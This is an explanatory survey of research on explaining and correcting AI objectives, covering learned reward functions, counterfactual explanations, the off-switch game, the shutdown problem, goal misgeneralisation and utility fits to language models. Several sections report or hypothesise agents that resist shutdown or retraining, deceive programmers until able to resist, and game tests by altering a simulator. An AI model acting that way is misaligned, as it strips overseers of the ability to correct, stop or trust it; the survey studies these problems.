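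The explanation "My goal was to reach the block" would have described an agent trained on this network well, but it would have been wrong about the reward function. The comparison "a grid with no block scores higher than a grid with one" shows the error. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the blocks, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward.

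In the grids the researchers tried, agents trained on the faulty learned reward did almost as well as agents trained on the correct one, even in a new grid with blocks in both corners. A network trained on the video game Seaquest similarly relied on the score shown on the screen. When the researchers removed the score, the network's predictions became much noisier, but an agent trained on those predictions still played about as well. An odd reward can therefore be harmless, so someone who finds one still has to check what it would lead an agent to do.

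### Two paths and their scores

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) automatically generate the kind of test cases that Michaud and colleagues had to invent by hand. A counterfactual trajectory explanation shows part of a path an agent took, an alternative path from the same starting point, and the average reward per step that the learned function gives each.

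In their example, a car drives straight ahead and scores +4. The score means little on its own. The viewer then sees an alternative in which the car swerves towards the other lane and scores +2, and can guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. This is a utility comparison with a path as its foil. It doesn't itemise what contributes to each score, so the viewer needs more pairs to find out which guess is right. Seeing the car swerve away from the other lane, for example, would help.

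The scores cover only the steps shown, whereas the Q-values of the game-playing agents also included the reward the agent expected later. A car might score low for a few seconds in order to score higher afterwards. The pair therefore explains what the function rewards, but only indirectly why the agent chose its path.

Any path has a huge number of alternatives. Wehner and colleagues choose among them using six criteria from research on explanation, which they combine into a weighted sum:

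| Criterion | What it favours | Most informative weight found |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward between the two paths | 0.98 |
| Proximity | Paths that are otherwise similar | 0.98 |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | 0.58 |
| State importance | Starting points where the agent strongly prefers some actions | 0.53 |
| Realism | Alternatives that score well, so that a trained agent might take them | 0.30 |
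| Sparsity | Short paths | 0.85 |

Some of these conflict. When the alternative scores lower than the original, as with the swerving car, widening the gap between their scores improves validity but reduces realism.

Two methods search for good pairs, and a third, which makes random moves from a random starting point, serves as a baseline. Starting from each point on the original path in turn, "Deviate and Continue" makes the agent do something different for three steps, then lets it act as usual until a random stopping point. It keeps the pair with the best weighted sum. Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimisation builds the alternative one action at a time. Before each action, it tries out several continuations, finishes each with random moves, and rates the resulting pairs. It then takes the action that led to the best ratings.

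### Testing the pairs on a stand-in for a person

The experiments took place in a simulated burning building, a six-by-six grid with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. The researchers trained an agent on this reward, recorded 1,000 demonstrations, and used the adversarial method to infer a reward function from them. Each search method then produced 1,000 pairs to explain the inferred function.

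The first experiment in Wehner's thesis measured how well each method satisfied the criteria, using a different random set of weights for each pair. The tree search did best but took nearly three times as long as Deviate and Continue.

The second looked for the criteria that make pairs informative. Wehner generated pairs using 30 sets of weights on the criteria, then trained neural networks, as stand-ins for people, on each set of pairs to predict the rewards of unseen paths. Of all the criteria, greater weight on validity was most strongly associated with better predictions, while weight on sparsity made little difference or was slightly harmful. Yet the best of the 30 sets gave sparsity a high weight, which Wehner and colleagues suspect was due to chance.

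In the third experiment, the networks were trained on 800 pairs produced by one method and tested on 600 pairs from all three. The last two columns of the table show the correlation (1 is perfect) between the networks' predictions and the learned reward function, first for single paths and then for the difference between the paths in a pair.

| Search method | Average quality | Seconds per pair | Single path | Difference |
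|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo search | 1.44 | 14.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Deviate and Continue | 1.32 | 5.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about 36% of the variation in reward. But when the test pairs came from the same method as the training pairs, the correlation was at least 0.95 for all three methods, even the random one. A learner tested only on familiar kinds of situation would have seemed to understand the reward function almost perfectly. The same could happen to a person who studies examples of a car's priorities and then answers questions about similar examples.

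Testing a network in place of people leaves most questions about people open. Nobody would look through 800 pairs, as Wehner acknowledges, though people may need fewer examples than a network does. The network also received 46 measurements of each path, such as the distance to the next person, which the researchers chose because they might affect the reward. A person looking at two paths has to notice those differences without help. Keeping the paths short may matter far more for people, because they can compare only a few features at once.

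The experiments also did not test whether pairing the paths helps, because every network saw pairs and none saw the same number of unrelated paths. Predicting a reward function is also different from finding fault with it. A person might predict it poorly overall and still notice that it penalises rescues, whereas a network has no wishes to compare it with. The experiments covered only one learned reward function in one environment.

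The criteria also make omissions harder to find. Suppose the parcel robot has learned a reward function that doesn't account for vases. The most useful pair would be two trips through the hall that differ only in whether the vase breaks, because their equal scores would show that breaking it doesn't affect the reward. But validity is higher when the rewards differ more, so this pair gets the lowest possible rating. A search that weights validity heavily would tend to show the owner pairs that differ in features that affect the reward, so the owner could miss the features the function leaves out.

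### Telling people the reward directly

If a reward function is a weighted sum of a few named features, people may not need examples, because someone can tell them the weights. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah proposed that people could teach a robot more efficiently if they could see the gaps in what it had learned about what they want.

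*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a wide range of explanations. Direct information about the reward worked well whether the function had few features or many. But mental workload was higher when people were given all or nearly all of the information, and people understood functions with more features less well. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective kind of explanation and were associated with a lower workload when there were many features.

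In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) studied what makes an abstraction good. Fifty-one people saw maps of five-by-five grids in which each square had a reward between −1 and +1. In one grid, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other it was random. The maps merged the squares into one to eight groups. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others grouped them by row or column, which was no simpler to read but much less informative.

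Participants then ranked parts of the grid by reward and drew the best path to a goal. The ranking's score was the number of pairwise comparisons it shared with the correct ranking, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across both rankings. If the correct order is A, B, C and someone answers A, C, B, the rankings share two of four distinct comparisons, so the score is 0.5. The path's score was the position of its reward between the worst possible (0) and the best possible (1). If the worst path earns −1 and the best earns 3, a path that earns 2 gets a score of 0.75.

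The table shows how these scores and results from a standard workload questionnaire varied with the maps. Distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts each square's reward as well as the map allows, and complexity is the amount of detail in the map.

| Correlation | Random grid | Steady grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score with distortion | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Path score with distortion | −0.68 | −0.63 |
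| Workload with complexity | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

More accurate maps led to better understanding, and more detailed ones generally took more effort. In a second experiment, with 47 people, the reward depended on colour. Accurate maps again helped people rank the features, but had no significant effect on their paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the maps in this experiment were harder to read. Knowing what an agent values also seems partly separate from knowing what it will do. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed several measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's, and found that they fell into two groups, one for each kind of knowledge.

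Unlike the experiments in the burning building, these studies tested people, but they measured whether people understood a reward, not whether they could tell that it was wrong. An abstraction could even hide a fault in the reward. If a summary grouped broken vases and trampled flowers under "small penalties", the owner would not learn that the penalty for breaking a vase was 8 instead of 50.

No experiment covered here compares direct information with pairs of trajectories. Direct information, such as a list of weights, is better when the weights exist and the features have names. Pairs of trajectories need only the scores, so they also work for a neural network that nobody can summarise as a list.

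### Accepting or rejecting the explanation

Brown and colleagues' driver's test can show that a robot has the wrong objective, but does not correct it. Mahmud and colleagues combine finding the fault with correcting it. Their agent learns a reward function from demonstrations, then revises it by explaining it. Some other methods start instead from a reward function that designers wrote and treat it as evidence of what they meant.

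The human picks a situation and asks the agent to explain its reward there. The agent gives the reward and an attribution, which shows how much each feature contributed. If the human rejects the explanation, the agent presents explanations from other reward functions that also fit the demonstrations, and the human chooses the one closest to what they intended. The human can also supply the correct attribution, though this is hard except in simple cases. The agent then looks for the reward function that best fits both the demonstrations and the feedback, and the process repeats until the human accepts the agent's explanation in every test situation.

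Suppose the human asks the self-driving car about a person crossing with dogs, and the attribution gives dogs a low weight. The car behaves correctly here, but the human can infer that it might not stop for dogs alone. The explanation reveals this possible fault even though the recordings never covered dogs crossing alone, and the human did not have to ask about it.

Mahmud and colleagues report that the method learned rewards closer to what people intended in five test domains, but the human has to be able to interpret the attributions. Suppose an attribution measures how much the reward for stopping falls when one thing is removed from the scene. If the correct function is "people or dogs" and the scene contains a person and dogs, removing the dogs changes nothing, because the person is reason enough to stop. The dogs therefore get a contribution of zero, just as they would under the function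 that leaves them out, and the human might reject the correct function. Comparing the scene with one that contains only the dogs would avoid this mistake, since only the correct function rewards stopping there.

### Reward models for language models

Companies that train language models also use learned rewards. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model then trains on those scores. The reward model gives each answer a single number, so a reader who sees that one answer scored higher than another has the same problem as the viewer of the two cars. The answers may differ in accuracy, length and tone, and the reader can't tell from the scores which difference mattered.

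Wehner suggested extending counterfactual explanations to such models by altering sentences instead of paths. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) does this for comparisons between two answers. The method rewrites the answers to vary high-level attributes, which are qualities people use to judge text, and checks whether the reward model's preference changes. A rewritten answer is a counterfactual if the preference reverses and a semifactual if it stays the same.

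Suppose a reward model scores a long, accurate answer above a short, accurate one. If padding the short answer reverses the ranking, length probably explains the original result. If adding a factual error to the long answer leaves the ranking unchanged, the error lowered that answer's score by less than the original gap between the two. The second result is a semifactual. Like the two trips through the hall with equal scores, it can reveal the kind of omission that a search for large differences would miss.

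One comparison shows only how the model treats those particular answers. The paper also collects results from many comparisons to find which attributes the model is generally sensitive to, and picks examples that represent its overall behaviour. Someone could then check whether the padded answer was an exception or part of a pattern.

The method cannot guarantee a counterfactual for every comparison, because the rewrites may all fail to reverse the preference. The paper also notes that the rewriting would ideally be more closely linked to the reward model. At present, a rewrite may miss the wording the model is most sensitive to. It may also change more than intended. If making an answer more polite also makes it longer, the reader would credit politeness with an effect of length.

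## An agent with an off switch: objectives that are hard to fix

Finding a fault in an objective is useful only if someone can correct it. People may be unable to write the right utility function, or the agent may gain by keeping the wrong one.

Suppose the parcel robot's owner plans to add penalties for broken vases and trampled flowers. The robot now takes the hall, which scores 95. After the change it will take the corridor, which scores 88 on its present utility function. Over 1,000 deliveries, the change would lower the robot's total by 7,000 units on that function. If the robot could predict this and lock its settings at a loss of less than 7,000 units, it would do so.

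Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, make the general argument that an agent maximising a function U has an incentive to stop its programmers from replacing U, because the replacement scores poorly under U. The incentive remains even if the agent understands that the programmers never intended U. The agent also has an incentive to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can usually score more by continuing to run.

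If the owner finds the settings locked and asks why, the robot could truthfully answer, "My goal is to deliver parcels." That answer leaves out the robot's resistance to the change, and it doesn't explain the lock, because the robot would deliver parcels with the new settings too. The robot would reveal its incentive if it answered, "The world in which you change my settings has lower utility than the world in which you don't." An itemised comparison would also show that the loss consists entirely of extra minutes.

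The owner learns this only if the robot is truthful and the owner chooses the right foil, which is the change to the robot rather than another route. Soares and colleagues warn that the same incentive could lead an agent to deceive its programmers, for example by behaving as they intended until it is powerful enough to resist correction. They doubt that penalties for deception would help, because the agent would still gain by influencing people in ways that the definition of deception does not cover.

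### The off-switch game

An agent might accept correction if it did not treat its utility function as certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

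Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the human and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human will allow the action only if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the human's decision has to depend on the action's value. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the action was good or bad, waiting would have no advantage.

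"My goal is to do what is best for you" would be a true explanation of any of the three choices. Comparing the outcomes explains why the robot left its switch alone. Waiting scores 8 units more than acting, and all 8 come from the harm the human would prevent.

### Confident robots and fallible humans

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth

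10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e.

The table shows how often the human can be wrong before the robot stops waiting.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human is never wrong | Error rate at which waiting stops being best | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
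| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the human might wrongly stop it. Sometimes people would want the robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

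Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot very uncertain, because it would then be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the loss of value was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

A utility comparison can help a person find out why a robot did not wait. With p = 0.9 and a human error rate of 20%, acting scores 7 and waiting scores 6.8. If the robot also gives its probabilities, the person can dispute either its confidence in the action or the error rate it assigns to them.

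Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a small error rate in a human's answers can make an agent do better by acting without asking. An assistant called Rob thinks a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking first has an expected utility of 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer could mislead him because he mishears it, or because she lies or is mistaken about what she wants.

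Rob may still value Alice's answer as information, but if the error rate is 2%, Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. Neth also points out that some agents would not want the information, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case and so worry more about misleading evidence.

The result also depends on the probabilities the robot starts with. Neth argues that these are presumably as hard to specify correctly as a utility function, so the off-switch game still faces the difficulty it was meant to avoid.

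### An agent that has learned all it can

In the game, the robot can learn the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn the value, and then decide. In the first example, waiting is worth 4.6 if the human is wrong 10% of the time. If the robot could disable its switch and reliably work out the action's value by itself, it would expect 6. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's deference depends on where else it can get information, as well as on how well calibrated it is.

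Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this objection. Suppose an agent thinks one of three utility functions is correct and starts to maximise the first. It sees its programmers approach the off switch and infers the first function is wrong. If it can't tell which of the other two is right, it may prefer to shut down and let people pursue what they want. But it may do better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows the right function, then maximising that function itself. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

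This would be harmless if the agent were sure to learn the right function, but the designers also have to write its learning rules, and they may get those wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is uncertain how to maximise people's "internal satisfaction". It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The explanation "I am still learning what you want" would sound reassuring, but the comparison "drugged people score higher than undrugged people" would show that the agent was learning the wrong thing.

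### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. As a simple case, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get people to press it.
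4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the utility function its programmers wrote for normal operation.

An obvious approach is to give the agent utility for shutting down, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose the agent gets 100 units of utility from normal operation, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and interfering with the button lowers the agent's utility by 5.

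| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make sure nobody presses it | Make sure someone presses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 95 | 15 |
| 150 | 125 | 95 | 145 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth about as much as continuing. But the value of continuing changes as the agent works. If it won a lottery, for example, it would expect more from staying on and would again have a reason to protect itself.

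A method called utility indifference, based on work by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the utility of shutting down to keep the two cases equal. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives its utility for shutting down plus a correction:

f(a) = (expected normal utility after a if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown utility after a if someone does).

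Every action then has the same expected utility whether or not someone presses the button. The agent will not give up anything to change the chance of a press, and it shuts down when the button is pressed.

Soares and colleagues show that such an agent still fails the second, third and fourth conditions. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It will not accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machinery obey shutdown commands, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose by failing to shut down properly.

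The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction therefore makes shutting down after tails worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. If it had no access to the button, it might do something destructive after tails so that people would press the button. It would also disable any device that pressed the button after heads, because its expected utility would be 0 with the device in place and 5 with it disabled.

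The explanation "My goal was to get heads" would not tell a programmer why the agent built the arm, which has no effect on the coin. The comparison "Building the arm scored 10 and watching scored 5" would show that something was wrong. If the agent also listed the utility of each outcome, the programmer could see that tails followed by shutdown scored as much as heads, and trace the fault to the correction.

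Even with a perfect correction, the programmers would still have to define "shut down". If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machines at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart would require part of the agent to keep running.

### Later results on shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that similar difficulties affect a wider class of agents. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers staying on to being shut down will try to prevent people from pressing the button, and one that prefers being shut down will try to get it pressed.

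Thornley then asks how often a useful agent could avoid both preferences. Suppose an agent discovers 0 to 5 facts in a run, which is either long or cut short by a shutdown. Between runs of equal length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long run. It can therefore be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of them. Each preference can give it a reason to interfere with the button.

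Interfering with the button usually means losing some utility, but Thornley proves that an agent willing to trade some utility now for more later will sometimes give up utility now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent, the more utility it will give up.

The argument about pairs assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that between any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley is exploring agents that have no preference between short and long runs, even when one of them improves slightly. If asked why it did not protect itself from shutdown, such an agent could not truthfully say that shutdown scored higher than staying on, or that the two scored the same. *The Veto Variable* points out that this approach would not require the agent to be uncertain about its objective.

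In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that Thornley's conclusions follow but questions what they show about real agents. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only what results. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when asked. An agent's preferences may similarly depend on whether someone has made a request. Thornley answers that nobody could be confident of having trained an agent to dislike manipulation strongly enough and in every form.

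Thorstad also argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, so showing that survival serves one goal does not show that it serves all of them together. The parcel robot resists because its utility function includes only deliveries and minutes. Thorstad adds that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can make agents perform much worse, so the size of the risk matters.

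Other researchers have changed the form of the utility function. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes work by Nayebi that provably meets criteria for corrigibility using lexicographic utilities, which rank considerations in strict order. If obeying the button came first, no number of parcels could outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the agent's task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five conditions, with an extension for agents that build other agents. The off-switch game, by contrast, assumes that the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility.

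### Treating the written function as evidence

A robot can also be uncertain about its objective even when its designers have written it down. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted.

In one example, Alice designs a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she rewards quick arrival and discourages driving on grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. A robot that took her function literally might drive through the lava.

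Their method works as follows:

1. The robot considers many possible true reward functions.
2. For each one, it asks how well the written function would have served Alice in the environment for which she designed it. The better it would have done there, the more probable she was to write it.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible function is, given what she wrote.
4. It plans cautiously, avoiding routes that would be very bad under some of the plausible functions.

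Alice's environment contained no lava, so her function would have worked equally well there whether she hated lava or did not mind it. The robot therefore cannot tell from her function how she feels about lava, and goes around it. In a harder version, Alice never gives the robot a way to identify lava, but it still avoids the unfamiliar terrain by reasoning from its raw sensor readings.

This changes what a utility comparison can tell people. Suppose the parcel robot's owner tested it in a house without vases, and the robot considers three penalties for breaking one equally plausible:

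| Possible penalty | Hall | Corridor | Which route wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 88 | Hall |
| 5 | 90 | 88 | Hall |
| 50 | 45 | 88 | Corridor |

The robot takes the corridor. It can explain that the hall scores higher under two of the three functions, by at most 7 units, but 43 units lower under the third. It can add that the choice depends on whether a broken vase is worse than seven extra minutes. The owner can answer that question without writing a new utility function. A robot that took its written function literally would have had no reason to raise it.

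With this method, the robot can also draw the wrong conclusion from an omission. If it had broken a vase during testing and the owner had not noticed, the robot would take the missing penalty as evidence that vases do not matter.

### When the human's belief is wrong

A designer may write a bad reward function because of a false belief about the world. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) give the example of an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the agent can do nothing afterwards. The user wants the safe state but has confused the switches, so they reward the agent for pressing the wrong one.

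Here the user's wishes are sound, but the reward function leads to the opposite of what they want. They would reject a reward function that worked, because they would expect it to lead to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that no single reward function may produce the desired result both in the world as the user imagines it and in the world as it is. They argue that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for one function that fits both. The example depends on rewarding the agent for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would have worked despite the user's confusion.

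Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore define misspecification by the user's expectations about which states the agent will visit and how often. A reward function the user considers adequate is misspecified if some policy optimal for the agent violates one of those expectations. The agent should try to meet the expectations directly, or recognise that it can't. Their algorithm uses the written reward to infer what the user might expect, then queries the user to check.

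The user could hear "My goal was to press the left switch" or "Pressing the left switch scored higher than pressing the right one" without noticing anything wrong, because both explanations agree with the reward function they wrote. They also need the agent to say that it predicts the left switch will lead to the unsafe state. The user can then correct their own belief about the switch and write a better reward function.

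Users can also leave out a requirement because of a false belief. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that a user who thinks a robot can't jump as high as a table may not mention that it should stay off the table.

### How much information does a safe objective need?

Designers can usually repair a fault once they find it, but the repair may expose another, as with the vase and the flower bed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much designers would have to specify in advance to make an objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and that stay fixed while a highly capable agent maximises them.

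One of their examples is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. This raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The agent could truthfully say, "My goal was to reduce outages", but an operator would learn far more if it compared the expected outcomes of loosening the thresholds and leaving them alone.

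Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the written objective must contain about what people want:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures the gap between an acceptable level of performance and roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward function. If the acceptable level is 0.5, the agent would achieve about 0.01 with the arbitrary function, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real figure would be far larger, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and the designer would need to describe millions or billions of them.

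A person who says whether they agree with the ranking in a utility comparison provides at most one bit. In the example with 2.3 million bits, they would have to judge at least 2.3 million comparisons before the agent started work.

The theorem does not prove that real AI systems will cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean performance below the acceptable level, which they set no higher than what an untrained agent would achieve. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. In reality, someone who learns that the owner dislikes broken vases can guess that the owner also dislikes broken plates.

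A second theorem allows some generalisation by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members are all equally good. The minimum then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that reaching a group may be as hard as reaching a single outcome, but they assume that an agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none. If the agent could reach a broad group such as "nothing gets broken" in most environments, the minimum could be small.

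The third theorem concerns agents with limited capabilities. If some untrained agents do better than others, then however little information an objective contains, an agent can do better than an untrained one by pursuing some version of that objective, with some limit on how hard it pursues it. The theorem does not specify where to set the limit. In practice, designers might stop training early or keep the agent's behaviour close to that of an earlier model, but this also limits what the agent can achieve.

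Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could specify less in advance if the agent kept learning what people want while it worked. People could then correct it as they saw the results, and it could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. This would work only if the agent did not expect to score higher by preventing corrections.

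## Trained systems with no written utility function: a coin-collecting game agent and language models

An agent trained with a correct reward function can still pursue something else. A training program uses the reward to adjust the agent's neural network, but the finished agent usually doesn't use the reward when choosing actions. Its objective is whatever the adjustments produced, and nobody has written that down. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares this with evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

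### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right beside a wall. The agent became good at reaching it, and could not have done so by memorising a few routes, because the game generates its levels automatically.

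Two goals fit this behaviour equally well, "to get the coin" and "to reach the end of the level". Comparing outcomes from the training levels alone does not show which goal the agent has, because an agent with either goal would prefer finishing a level to dying on the way, as this one did.

To separate the goals, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in a new situation remains competent but pursues a different goal from the one its designers meant the reward to teach. The CoinRun agent did badly even though its reward function was correct, unlike the CoastRunners boat, which did well on a flawed one.

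Even with the coin moved, many levels are weak evidence of the agent's goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. If an agent that wanted the coin would always get it, seeing an agent collect one coin would multiply the odds that it wanted the coin, rather than only moved right, by just 1 ÷ 0.555 = 1.8. Levels where the coin is out of the way are the most informative. In one of these, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

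More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, and it kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied across quite a large region in the top right corner. Designers also have to know which two goals to separate.

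Armstrong and colleagues instead designed a program that let a person choose the agent's goal. The program used the training levels and unlabelled images from new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. It could then show the person two images, each of a situation that one candidate scored highly, and ask which was right. One answer was enough because the candidates scored the pictured outcomes differently. After further training on the candidate that the person would choose, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates without asking anyone. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test covered only one game, in which the right goal was one of the two candidates.

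### An agent whose two parts disagree

The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A utility comparison based on the critic would therefore have ranked the end of the level above the coin, revealing that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

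But it would have been misleading about which goal the agent had learned. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just as the agent touched the wall. Yet in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The actor had learned to move right, although the critic had learned to value the wall. Juozapaitis and colleagues could explain their agents' choices by comparing values because those agents chose whichever action had the highest value. Here the actor chose the action, so the critic's values were not the reasons for the choice.

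Langosco and colleagues also needed to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that was simply failing. They used the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares how well a goal and a mechanical rule describe a system's behaviour. In a small grid, the method assigned a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a program that headed for the goal's old position, and about 7% to one that had memorised a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else.

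### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

The CoinRun agent cannot answer questions, but a language model can state a goal and say which of two outcomes it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such preferences to fit a utility function to each of 23 models:

1. They described two states of the world, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". One possible outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property.
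2. They repeated the question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.
3. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model's answers can vary from one time to the next.
4. They looked for the averages and variances that best reproduced the model's choices, using the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

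where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

The set contained 500 outcomes. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and a utility function predicted those preferences better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Larger models also gave gambles utilities that were closer to the average utility of the possible results. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

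Mazeika and colleagues then compared quantities of different goods, including human lives. They fitted the curve U(N) = a × ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good and calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, appeared to value one life in Japan as much as roughly 10 in the United States. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly.

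If these rankings are real, comparing outcomes reveals something that the model's stated goals don't show. But the curve can turn a modest gap in utility into a large ratio. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b makes one life in one country equal to e^2.3, or about 10, lives in the other.
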